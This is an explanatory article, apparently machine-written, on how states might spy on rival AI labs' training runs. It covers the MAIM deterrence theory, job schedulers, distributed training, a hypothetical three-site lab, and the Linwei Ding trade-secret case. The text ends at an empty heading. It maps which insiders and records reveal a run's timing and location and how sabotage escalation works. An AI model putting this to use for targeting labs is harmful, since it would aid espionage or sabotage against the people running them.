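# Human sources and cyber espionage on rival AI labs' training schedules and cluster locations

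## Why states would spy on a rival's training runs

Espionage on AI training means covertly finding out which computations matter to the AI models that another country's developers are building, where those computations run and when they will finish. The developers are mostly companies, which people in the field call labs. Interest centers on frontier AI. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, by a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses that term for cutting-edge, general-purpose systems. A frontier training run is a large computation that produces or substantially improves one of the most capable AI models.

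The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that the intelligence agencies, together with the Department of Energy and several other bodies, collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. A researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called the recommendation critical and pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose rise seemed to surprise many American policymakers. The researcher also noted that some open sources had drawn attention to the company months earlier, so secrecy explains only part of that surprise.

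Americans assume that China is interested in US labs too. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told a July 2026 House Intelligence Committee hearing that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

### How a frontier model is made

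A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, in several overlapping stages.

Researchers start by testing changes to a model's design, data or training method on a small scale, and keep the ones that help. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), developers worked out around half of the new methods behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight high-end AI chips supply, or roughly 10^21 arithmetic operations in total. Scher regards clusters of that size as effectively undetectable. But many ideas that do well in a small test do badly in a big one, so labs repeat the promising tests with more chips, which makes the work easier to notice.

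Pre-training comes next. The model receives an enormous quantity of text, and often images, and predicts each next piece from what came before. After every batch, the training program adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. The chips have to exchange results throughout, so developers want them close together or connected by very fast links. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, counts a use of computing power as large-scale when it takes thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

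The length of such a run follows from a division:

T = C / (N × s × u)

Here C is the total number of operations the run needs, N the number of chips, s the top speed of one chip, and u the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. For example, a run of 10^26 operations on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40% of that speed, lasts 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. An outsider who has counted the chips correctly still doesn't know C or u, or whether the lab will move half the chips to another project next week.

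After pre-training, labs use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts. A lab can put the same pre-trained model through several rounds of this, so training may continue long after pre-training ends.

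Throughout training, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. If hardware fails, the run resumes from the latest checkpoint and loses only the work done since. Developers also test checkpoints to track the model's progress. Checkpoints matter to a foreign government because a surviving copy limits the damage that any interruption can do, and because anyone who obtains a copy has the model as it stood when the copy was saved.

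### Clusters, job schedulers and cloud providers

A cluster is a large group of AI chips, at one site or several, networked to work on one computation. Most clusters handle several kinds of work, so experiments, a pre-training run, reinforcement learning and the service that answers customers may all need the same chips. A program called the job scheduler determines which computation runs on which chips, when, and with what priority. A researcher submits a job, requesting a number of chips, and the scheduler queues it, starts it when chips are free, and may delay or interrupt it for something more urgent.

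The scheduler's records therefore bring together facts that an outside observer would struggle to assemble. But a job may have an internal name that means nothing to an outsider, and the scheduler can work without information about why the job matters. The records also go out of date quickly, and a chip allocation collected today may be wrong by the evening.

Labs may own their chips or rent them from a cloud provider. According to the White House, companies that want large-scale computing power must often sign long-term contracts with hyperscalers, the largest cloud providers. A lab that owns its cluster can keep the sensitive facts largely among its own staff and contractors, but when a lab rents, some of the provider's employees also know how many chips it has reserved, at which site and for how long, even if nobody has told them what model the lab is training.

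Outside observation can locate a rival's data centers and give some idea of their size. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists visual and thermal imaging, patterns of power consumption and customs data on AI hardware among the available methods. But outside observation doesn't show what the chips are computing, because a busy cluster looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model, running experiments or serving customers.

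### What a government would do with the information

A state could use intelligence about a rival's training runs to sabotage them, or to threaten to. The most discussed argument about such sabotage comes from a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

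The paper argues that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could overpower every other state. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would hold back, so they would prefer to disable the project while they still could. A state that expects this has a reason not to try to build superintelligence. Espionage comes first because saboteurs need to know what to target. The paper's escalation ladder, which ranks hostile steps by severity, also starts with espionage, then climbs through covert sabotage and overt cyberattacks to physical attacks.

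Intelligence matters more for MAIM than the nuclear comparison suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas MAIM works by preemption. A state retaliates after it has been attacked, but to preempt, it must judge from whatever its intelligence services can learn that a rival's project has become dangerous and that it is time to act.

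Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. They cite projections that this would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. But the change from AI that assists researchers to AI that replaces them happens in software and working habits, so it could take place without changing how the building looks.

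The two write that intelligence services need little reason to watch a rival's AI development, because such work is their job even when the stakes are low. This is persuasive evidence that states would try to spy, but it is less informative about whether they would succeed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is among the critiques arguing that MAIM underestimates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

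*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to superintelligence, says an American project would face a dilemma, because adversaries who can spy on it may keep pace and those who cannot may resort to military force. If this is right, perfect secrecy would bring danger as well as advantage to the country that achieved it.

The other reason to spy is to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement on AI, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence activities among six possible layers of verification. According to the notes on the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), every party would keep looking for violations on its own. Governments could also tell each other some of what their spies would otherwise look for. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes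 that they exchange the locations of major AI data centers and updates on their internal capabilities.

A state that wants to sabotage a rival's training run needs exact, current facts about one project. Before it can trust an agreement, though, it needs confidence that no hidden project exists anywhere, and a source inside one lab can provide only a small part of that.

### Three means of collection

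A human source is a person who passes on non-public information, knowingly or not. The source may be a researcher, a technician at a cloud provider, or an acquaintance who repeats something heard at dinner. Human sources can explain what a piece of information means. For example, an employee may know that an unremarkable internal name refers to the company's most important training run of the year, and that the leadership has lost confidence in that run.

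Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications, drawn either from their content or just from who contacts whom and when. If two teams that rarely spoke start exchanging messages at all hours, they have probably begun working on something together, though an analyst cannot tell what it is from the pattern alone.

Cyber espionage is covert entry into computer systems to read what they hold rather than to damage them. It appeals to states spying on a rival's training runs because it can reach the records themselves, rather than someone's memory or opinion of them.

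Intelligence services combine human sources with cyber espionage. David Shedd, a former acting director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in June 2026 that China's campaign for American technology blends both with academic collaboration and commercial investment, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*. Proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements also combine these methods. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how agencies could watch a rival's AI researchers for changes in behavior that hint at a secret project, search for hidden data centers, and try to penetrate the rival's own intelligence services.

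In a case from October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). OpenAI used its own AI models to identify the object, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). If the charge proves accurate, the case combined an insider's access with a listening device, so it does not fit neatly under any one heading.

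### Monitoring and theft

A state may spy on a rival's AI project to monitor it or to steal from it. Monitoring gathers facts about the project, such as whether a run has started, where it is taking place and when it should end. Such a fact fits into one sentence and may be worthless a month later. Theft takes the weights, code or methods. The weights of a large model can fill terabytes, and they remain useful for as long as the model is worth running. Monitoring gives a government warning but, unlike theft, brings it no closer to having a frontier model.

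Most of the public evidence concerns theft. At the July hearing, the former officials spoke of China stealing proprietary AI technology. According to Defense One, the motive is that stolen research lets a rival close a gap without spending the time and money to do the work itself. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes a September 2026 warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA about distillation, where a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Distillation doesn't require a source inside the lab or reveal the lab's schedule. The case that states would spy to monitor training rests mainly on strategic reasoning and on plans like the White House's.

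The same access can reveal a rival's training plans and expose its technology. Someone who can see which jobs are running on a cluster may also be able to reach the storage that holds the checkpoints. A microphone in a meeting room will pick up a dispute about a training method as readily as the date a run should end. In its statement on the recorder, OpenAI said it had so far found no sign that the employee had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data (Kolinichenko 2026, *OpenAI утверждает, что в ее офисе найдено записывающее устройство*, in Russian translation). That finding concerns the theft of files and doesn't address what somebody might have learned by listening.

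A government might steal a model to find out how dangerous it is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an option that governments gain access to models, possibly through espionage, to evaluate them. A lab whose model was stolen would have little reason to believe that this was the motive.

The same doubt applies to network intrusions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that campaigns meant to cause damage are hard to distinguish from those meant only to spy, and that spying campaigns are mostly easy to convert into damaging ones. The difference may hardly matter to the engineers who have to expel the intruder, but it matters a good deal to a government deciding how to respond, because MAIM's ladder puts espionage and covert sabotage on separate rungs and the victim may be unable to tell which rung its rival has reached.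 AI-driven intrusion tools might make intent somewhat easier to judge, since investigators could examine a captured one. Even then, proof that the tool was built to spy would reassure the victim only if the intruder could not easily update it or replace it with something more aggressive.

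## Which run matters, where it runs and when

A government that wants to locate a rival's training run needs to know whether the run exists, whether it matters more than the lab's other runs, which sites are running it, what stage it has reached, and whether it could resume elsewhere from a checkpoint if something stopped it. Different people in the lab would know the answers, and different records would contain them.

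| Question | Who would know | What record would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the run exist? | The researchers on it, the cluster's operators, whoever approved the chips | An entry in the job scheduler, a budget approval |
| Does it matter more than the others? | Research leaders, or possibly nobody yet | Planning documents, test results from checkpoints |
| Which sites execute it? | Infrastructure engineers, and the cloud provider's staff if the lab rents | The scheduler's chip allocations |
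| What stage has it reached? | The team running it | The training log, which counts completed steps |
| Could it resume elsewhere? | Infrastructure and storage engineers | Storage records of checkpoint copies, results of past restarts |

A person can easily know one of these things and not the others. A researcher on a run may be able to explain the training method in detail without knowing which state the chips are in.

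A busy cluster looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing, so outside observation can't replace human sources. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective for checking a wide range of claims.

Whether a training run exists is usually the easiest of the five to establish. It is also the least informative about a big lab, which nearly always has a model training. It matters most when a government has promised not to train models above a certain size, or when a company may be hiding a project from most of its staff.

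Someone with access to a training run's log can tell how far the run has progressed by comparing the steps completed with the steps planned. Outsiders have much less information. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute's annual survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training duration of several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outside estimates can still be imprecise after a model is released. When the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the run behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 after its release, partly from satellite imagery, it estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and used 40,000 to 100,000 chips. Multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives a range of 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days, a more than fourfold difference.

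### Why significance is the hardest question

Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets, which are facts that somebody knows and is withholding, from mysteries, which have no answer yet. An intelligence service with good enough access can learn a secret. The number of Soviet missiles during the Cold War was a secret, but nobody in Moscow could have told a spy in 1980 whether the Soviet Union would last another fifteen years.

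The sites that execute a run and the number of steps completed are secrets. The run's significance is often a mystery at first, even to the lab, which launches the run hoping a new method will work and may find out only when it tests a checkpoint weeks later. The significance then becomes a secret, known at first to only a few people. A source who reported before the test that the run was nothing special would have accurately described what the lab believed.

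A source can still report what the lab's leaders expect from a run, because their expectations are secrets too. What the lab gives up for the run is also evidence of those expectations. For example, a company that takes chips away from paying customers to speed up one run evidently expects a lot from it. But leaders can be wrong about their own research, and a spy who reports their opinions accurately will repeat their mistakes.

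The important run is harder to pick out because the same chips do so much other work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that roughly a tenth of this paid for final training runs, the ones that directly produced released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and other work. OpenAI also spent about $1.8 billion on computing power to serve customers that year, so by these figures final runs took around 7% of its total computing spending.

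To reach its estimate, Epoch started from press reports of OpenAI's spending, subtracted the estimated cost of each released model's final run, and treated the remainder as spending on everything else. Both numbers are uncertain. The spending figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter, and it is unclear how OpenAI separates "training" from "research".

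Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of spending on research and development computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, which Denain and Wu could only estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding that family of models lowers the share to about 12%, which they consider too low because they could not also exclude the experiments behind those models. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments.

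OpenAI's proportions may well have changed since 2024. Anthropic's recent stock market filing gives newer figures, but they don't separate experiments from final runs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

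An outsider who learns only that a lab's chips are busy with research should therefore assume that they are probably not training the next flagship model. But Epoch counts a run as final only if it led to a released model, so a run whose model the lab kept for its own researchers would fall into the other 90%. To a government worried about AI systems building their successors, that run might be the most important one.

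A rival can't reliably identify the run that matters by its size. OpenAI historically used about 100 times more training computation for each new generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. A rival that ranked OpenAI's runs by size would have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. Epoch AI also points out that DeepSeek stayed close behind OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of the training computation.

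The crucial discovery may also come in an experiment too small to stand out. Denain and Wu argue that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. A rival that wants to catch up might therefore care less about the big run than about a short, earlier experiment. A rival that wants to stop the project may be too late if it waits for the big run, because by then the lab already has the method and can use it again.

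### Where a run executes

Chips are easier to trace to an owner than to a building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports from Epoch AI's data that of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them but had identified the facilities housing only 15%. The search covered only facilities large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so an intelligence service that made a serious effort should do better. The paper suggests that human sources and whistleblowers might fill some of the gap, although smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

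Someone who knows a data center's location and owner may still be wrong about who uses it. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX owns large data centers and rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. A large site also may not be training a frontier model, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to other things.

Leading labs also spread their work across different chips and cloud providers. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and matches each kind of work to the chips that suit it best. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software the company built to assign work to different chips across several cloud providers. An outsider trying to locate one of its runs therefore has many places to consider. The cloud providers have a better view, and the company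 warns in its filing that these providers, which are also its competitors, may "gain insight" into its computing needs.

A single training run can be spread across several sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every batch, so groups of chips hundreds of kilometers apart would spend much of their time waiting. A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) avoids most of this waiting by having each site train its own copy of the model independently for a set number of steps before the sites average their changes. If that number is 50, the sites exchange results once every 50 steps instead of after every step.

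Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo goes further by sending the model in parts, letting the chips keep working during the exchange, and rounding off the numbers it sends. Clark, in *Import AI 398*, reports that this reduces the required bandwidth about 100-fold for similar quality. He argues that such methods invalidate the common assumption in AI policy that controlling AI means monitoring large data centers. The evidence for Streaming DiLoCo at the time came from simulations and from training models of up to 4 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards.

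Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled how well these methods would work at larger scales. The efficiency loss appears as a single factor:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_throughput is the number of operations the scattered chips perform, and C_local is the number a single cluster would have needed to make the same progress. The factor η lies between 0 and 1. In Rahman's deliberately harsh scenarios, a developer is hiding from regulators, so each node has no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and the nodes communicate over consumer-grade internet. Matching the training computation of DeepSeek-V3 takes seven such nodes, with η at about 0.60. Matching Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took over ten times as much computation, requires 625 nodes, and η falls to about 0.15. Most of the loss occurs because the separate copies of the model drift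 apart as they train, and averaging many of them wastes computation.

A lab that connected three large sites with fast fiber would have far fewer copies to reconcile, so it should lose much less. Rahman cites an earlier study by Sevilla and Troynikov, who sketched a 10-gigawatt system of 23 data centers connected by 4,800 km of fiber and concluded it was technically feasible.

Rahman notes that frontier developers still prefer to keep their chips together, partly because one crew can then maintain everything. Scher and Thiergart expect that without restrictions on AI development, large runs will likely take place in a few large data centers, and that widely scattered training would mainly attract states trying to violate an agreement. Most frontier pre-training runs therefore probably still use only a few sites. Reinforcement learning may use more, since Rahman considers it easier to distribute.

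A lab may be able to move a training run that now occupies one site. It needs a recent checkpoint, enough free chips at the new site, and software that works on those chips. To restart training, the checkpoint has to include some running averages as well as the weights, which in a common setup takes about 14 bytes per weight. The checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights would then be 14 terabytes, which a link carrying 100 gigabits a second could transfer in about 19 minutes. Finding tens of thousands of free chips is harder, because customers or other researchers are normally using them.

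A storage engineer could reveal whether copies exist at another site. Unless the lab has practiced a restart, even its staff can only partly know how long one would take. The newest methods also make moving a run harder to distinguish from continuing it. A 2026 version of DiLoCo that Rahman describes tolerates some hardware failures and can mix chip types in one run, so losing a site might slow the training without stopping it.

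### How quickly the facts go out of date

Perishable information is true when someone collects it and soon ceases to be. The facts about a training run perish at very different speeds.

Information about a site's location stays accurate for years because data centers don't move and their contracts are long. Forlini reports that Anthropic's main group of computing deals runs for one to 20 years, and that the company has begun signing five-year leases to set up its own data centers.

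Information about who uses a site, and for what kind of work, stays accurate for months. In 2026 Anthropic started using an older cluster that had served Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, poorly for training. According to Tom's Hardware, the site suited Anthropic because answering customers' queries doesn't require chips to stay as tightly synchronized as training does. Anyone who still listed it as an xAI training site had the right location but the wrong user and purpose.

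Run schedules last for weeks. A hardware fault or a disappointing test can delay the finish, and extra chips can bring it forward.

A list of a cluster's current jobs may be out of date within hours. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). If so, the same chips might serve customers in the afternoon and train a model that night.

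A simple model gives a sense of how much these differences matter. Suppose that facts of a certain kind change at random and last L days on average. The probability that one of them still holds t days after collection is:

P = e^(−t/L)

For a report that is three weeks old (t = 21), P is about 98% if site locations last three years on average. It is 89% for hardware allocations that last six months, 47% for schedules that last four weeks, and practically zero for jobs that last twelve hours. These lifetimes are only illustrative, but they differ so much that moderate errors in them wouldn't change the order.

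The model probably overstates how long a spy's information stays accurate, because labs don't change their plans at random. They move chips toward a run when it starts to look important, so facts about the run a rival most wants to follow are likely to go out of date the fastest.

### An invented lab with three sites

A hypothetical lab has 100,000 identical chips, with 50,000 at Site A, 30,000 at Site B and 20,000 at Site C. On day 0 it is running forty jobs. A pre-training run uses 36,000 chips at Site A and has 45 days left. A reinforcement learning run uses 12,000 chips at Site B and has 60 days left. Two services answer customers, one on 10,000 chips at Site B and the other on 16,000 at Site C. The remaining thirty-six jobs are experiments, which share the other 26,000 chips. A source correctly reports all of this, and also that the lab's leaders consider the pre-training run the most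 important.

On day 9, researchers test a checkpoint from the reinforcement learning run and find the model is far better than anyone had predicted. The lab pauses the pre-training run and spends a day moving the reinforcement learning run onto its 36,000 chips. The reinforcement learning run had 51 days left on 12,000 chips, or 612,000 chip-days of work. On 36,000 chips, this takes 17 days if the chips work as efficiently in the larger group. Training restarts on day 10 and should finish on day 27.

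The source's report reaches an analyst on day 21.

| | Report from day 0 | Situation on day 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and chips | Three sites, 100,000 chips | The same |
| Most important run | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning |
| Where the reinforcement learning run executes | 12,000 chips at Site B | 36,000 chips at Site A |
| When it should finish | Day 60 | Day 27 |
| Pre-training run | 45 days left | Paused, with no finish date |
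| Experiments | Thirty-six named jobs | Most have ended, and others have replaced them |
| Checkpoints of the reinforcement learning run | Site B only | Sites A and B |

The source was accurate and honest, but the analyst now thinks the reinforcement learning run has 39 days left when it has six. An analyst who ignored that run and focused on the largest job would at least be watching the right site, though for the wrong reason. One job still occupies 36,000 chips at Site A, and the building looks the same from outside as it did three weeks earlier.

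A newer report would correct most of the table. But better access on day 0 would not have revealed which run would be decisive, because the lab didn't know yet either.

The move also changes the effect of an interruption. On day 21, the reinforcement learning run has 216,000 chip-days of work left. If Site A went offline and the run returned to its old 12,000 chips at Site B, the remaining work would take 18 days instead of six. If the lab copies a checkpoint to Site B once a day, it would also lose up to a day of Site A's work, which would take up to three days to redo at Site B. The model would be 12 to 15 days late, provided the lab could free the chips at once. The analyst's report instead places the run and its only checkpoints at Site B, so losing that site would appear to destroy the whole run.

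## People who could tell: recruited insiders, defectors, whistleblowers and former staff

The source in the invented lab still worked there and could have sent a second report once the reinforcement learning run moved to Site A, unlike someone who had resigned on day 0. A government that relies on human sources therefore needs to know whether each of them is still getting new information, as well as what they know and why they are talking.

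A recruited insider works on a rival's project and knowingly passes information to a foreign government, perhaps for money, out of conviction or under pressure. The job keeps the insider's knowledge current, but every contact with the government risks discovery, so someone who sees the training schedule each morning may report only every few weeks.

A defector leaves an organization or country and tells the other side what they know. Defectors can answer questions at length, so they are usually better than insiders at explaining how a lab works, such as who really makes the decisions and which internal deadlines people take seriously. But they learn nothing new about the lab after they leave. The lab also knows who has left and can rename projects or move work, which may make a defector's information go out of date faster.

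Most people who leave a lab join another company or start one rather than defect, and confidentiality agreements often still bind them. A few speak publicly. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie* (2026) introduced Coxon as a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about where the technology was heading. Readers may learn a lot from such a warning about what researchers fear, but nothing about what each cluster is running.

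A whistleblower is an insider who deliberately reveals what they regard as wrongdoing or a broken rule. Some keep their jobs and continue to learn about the lab's work. Because they choose information that shows wrongdoing, they have little reason to reveal when a lawful training run will finish. If a treaty limited the size of training runs, an oversized run would itself be a violation, and whistleblowers would become much more useful to a foreign government. However, they tend to go to a regulator or a journalist, so the lab may learn of the disclosure at the same time as its rivals.

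Some people reveal things without meaning to. An electrician may complain that a building's handover date has moved forward by two months. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. In a personal blog post, which *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates and discusses, he expected AI to write them about as well as he does within six months to a year. Liu was reflecting on his career, but a foreign government worried about AI taking over AI research would also see a current employee's estimate of how soon AI might take over his own work.

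The table shows how much the differences in access matter. It gives the probability that a fact still holds, using the previous section's model of perishable information, P = e^(−t/L), and the same illustrative lifetimes. The first column might describe an insider's latest report, and the other two the knowledge of someone who left the lab six months or two years ago.

| Kind of fact (average lifetime) | 10 days old | Six months old | Two years old |
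|---|---|---|---|
| Site location (three years) | 99% | 85% | 51% |
| Hardware allocation (six months) | 95% | 37% | 2% |
| Run schedule (four weeks) | 70% | Under 1% | Practically zero |

Former staff can therefore still know where clusters are long after their knowledge of training schedules has become useless. An insider's advantage also depends heavily on how often they can report. If 40 days pass between contacts, the chance that the last reported schedule still holds falls to 24% by the next contact.

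### What each role could know

The table lists what people in five roles could plausibly know about a training run's significance, location and timing. Practices vary between labs, and some restrict what their staff can see.

| Role | Significance | Place | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher on the run | Knows the method and the test results, but perhaps not how the run ranks against others | Often doesn't need to know | Knows the planned steps and current progress |
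| Infrastructure engineer | Sees the job's priority, perhaps without the reason for it | Knows in detail | Sees progress, faults and restarts |
| Executive | Knows what the leadership expects and what it has given up for the run | Knows the main sites and contracts | Knows target dates, rarely today's progress |
| Cloud provider's account staff | Can only guess from the size and urgency of the order | Know which sites the customer has reserved | Know when the reservation starts and ends |
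| Construction or maintenance contractor | Usually knows nothing | Knows one site very well | Knows when the building or its power supply should be ready |

The dates in the last column are easy to confuse. If a contractor says a site will be ready in March, a run there could start in March at the earliest. If an account manager says a reservation ends in December, the customer must finish or renew by then, but may run a dozen different jobs before that date.

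In the invented lab, the researchers who tested the checkpoint on day 9 learned at once that the reinforcement learning run had become the important one. Over the next few days they would have seen it speed up, but they might not have known that it had moved from Site B to Site A. The infrastructure engineers knew exactly which 36,000 chips it had moved to and could tell that somebody wanted it finished quickly, though perhaps not why. If the lab rents Site A, the provider's account staff would have noticed nothing, because the reservation stayed at 50,000 chips. A technician replacing cooling pumps there wouldn't have noticed anything either.

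The executive who agreed to pause the pre-training run probably knew all three facts that week, since the decision required them. Whoever divides the lab's chips among its projects would probably know them too. Most other staff know only one or two, so a government would have to combine reports from several people. This can be difficult because the researcher may know the run by a project name and the engineer by a job number. Unless somebody can match the name to the number, an analyst may mistake accurate reports about one run for reports about two different runs.

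### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented case of an insider taking AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives prosecutors' fullest account of what he took. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software platform for its AI data centers. The job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the data centers' hardware and software, and about the models and applications that ran on them.

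The prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Two covered TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs itself, and the machines that contain them. One covered Google's systems for GPUs, the AI chips it buys from another company, and two covered a custom network card and its software. The last two, one for TPUs and one for GPUs, were design documents for software that, among other things, allocates groups of connected chips to different workloads.

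Prosecutors also described Google's Cluster Management System, a job scheduler that organizes and prioritizes tasks and assigns them to hardware, and called it the "brain" of the data centers. Ding founded a startup in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, that proposed to build a similar system. One of its documents referred to experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and proposed to replicate and upgrade it.

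Ding uploaded files to a personal account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. The first indictment, which the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced in March 2024, put the number at more than 500. Eleven months later, prosecutors raised it to more than 1,000.

Google missed these uploads at the time. In December 2023 it detected a newer upload within six days, which Ding had made from China. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not learn until around December 29 that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 587 days after the first.

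Google already had the records that exposed Ding, but it searched them because he had pitched publicly to investors. Someone who took the same files for an intelligence service would have had no reason to appear on stage in Beijing. But Google noticed the December upload in less than a week, so 587 days isn't a reliable guide to how long detection normally takes.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a charge that requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described more than 2,000 pages of stolen material and presented the thefts as committed for China's benefit. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence but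 let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that Ding had, at most, come to want to "make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he also called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

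The theft counts alone carried up to ten years each. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

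The US government still treats the matter as a foreign threat. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, the investment firm whose startup program backed Zhisuan; and three related entities, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so the department didn't need to show that a government had directed the theft.

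### What the Google files would reveal about a run

Anyone who held Ding's files would know a lot about how Google trains models but very little about any particular run. A run's length is T = C / (N × s × u). The files would help in estimating s, the top speed of a chip, because they included details of chip performance. They might also help with u, the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, since the software that coordinates the chips affects how long they wait for each other. But design documents don't contain C, the number of operations the run needs, or N, the number of chips Google assigned to it.

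The same gap applies to the allocation software. Its design documents could explain how Google matches chips to workloads, but none of the seven categories covers records of which job had which chips at a given time. The files could still help an analyst interpret such a record obtained elsewhere. For example, they might show which kinds of chips the software can combine in one group, and so which sites could take over an interrupted run.

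The designs also stay useful much longer than the schedules. A chip that Google installed in 2022 may run for years, so a competitor could still learn from its specifications long after every job from that year had ended. This made the files worth stealing for a startup founder but of little use for monitoring a rival's training.

Ding might have been more informative than his files. His authorized access extended to models and applications, so he may have been able to answer questions about current work. Nothing in the charges suggests that anyone asked him to. An insider who reported on training throughout the 587 days could have covered ten consecutive runs of 58 days, the length in the earlier example.

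### Motives, and recognizing what a source says

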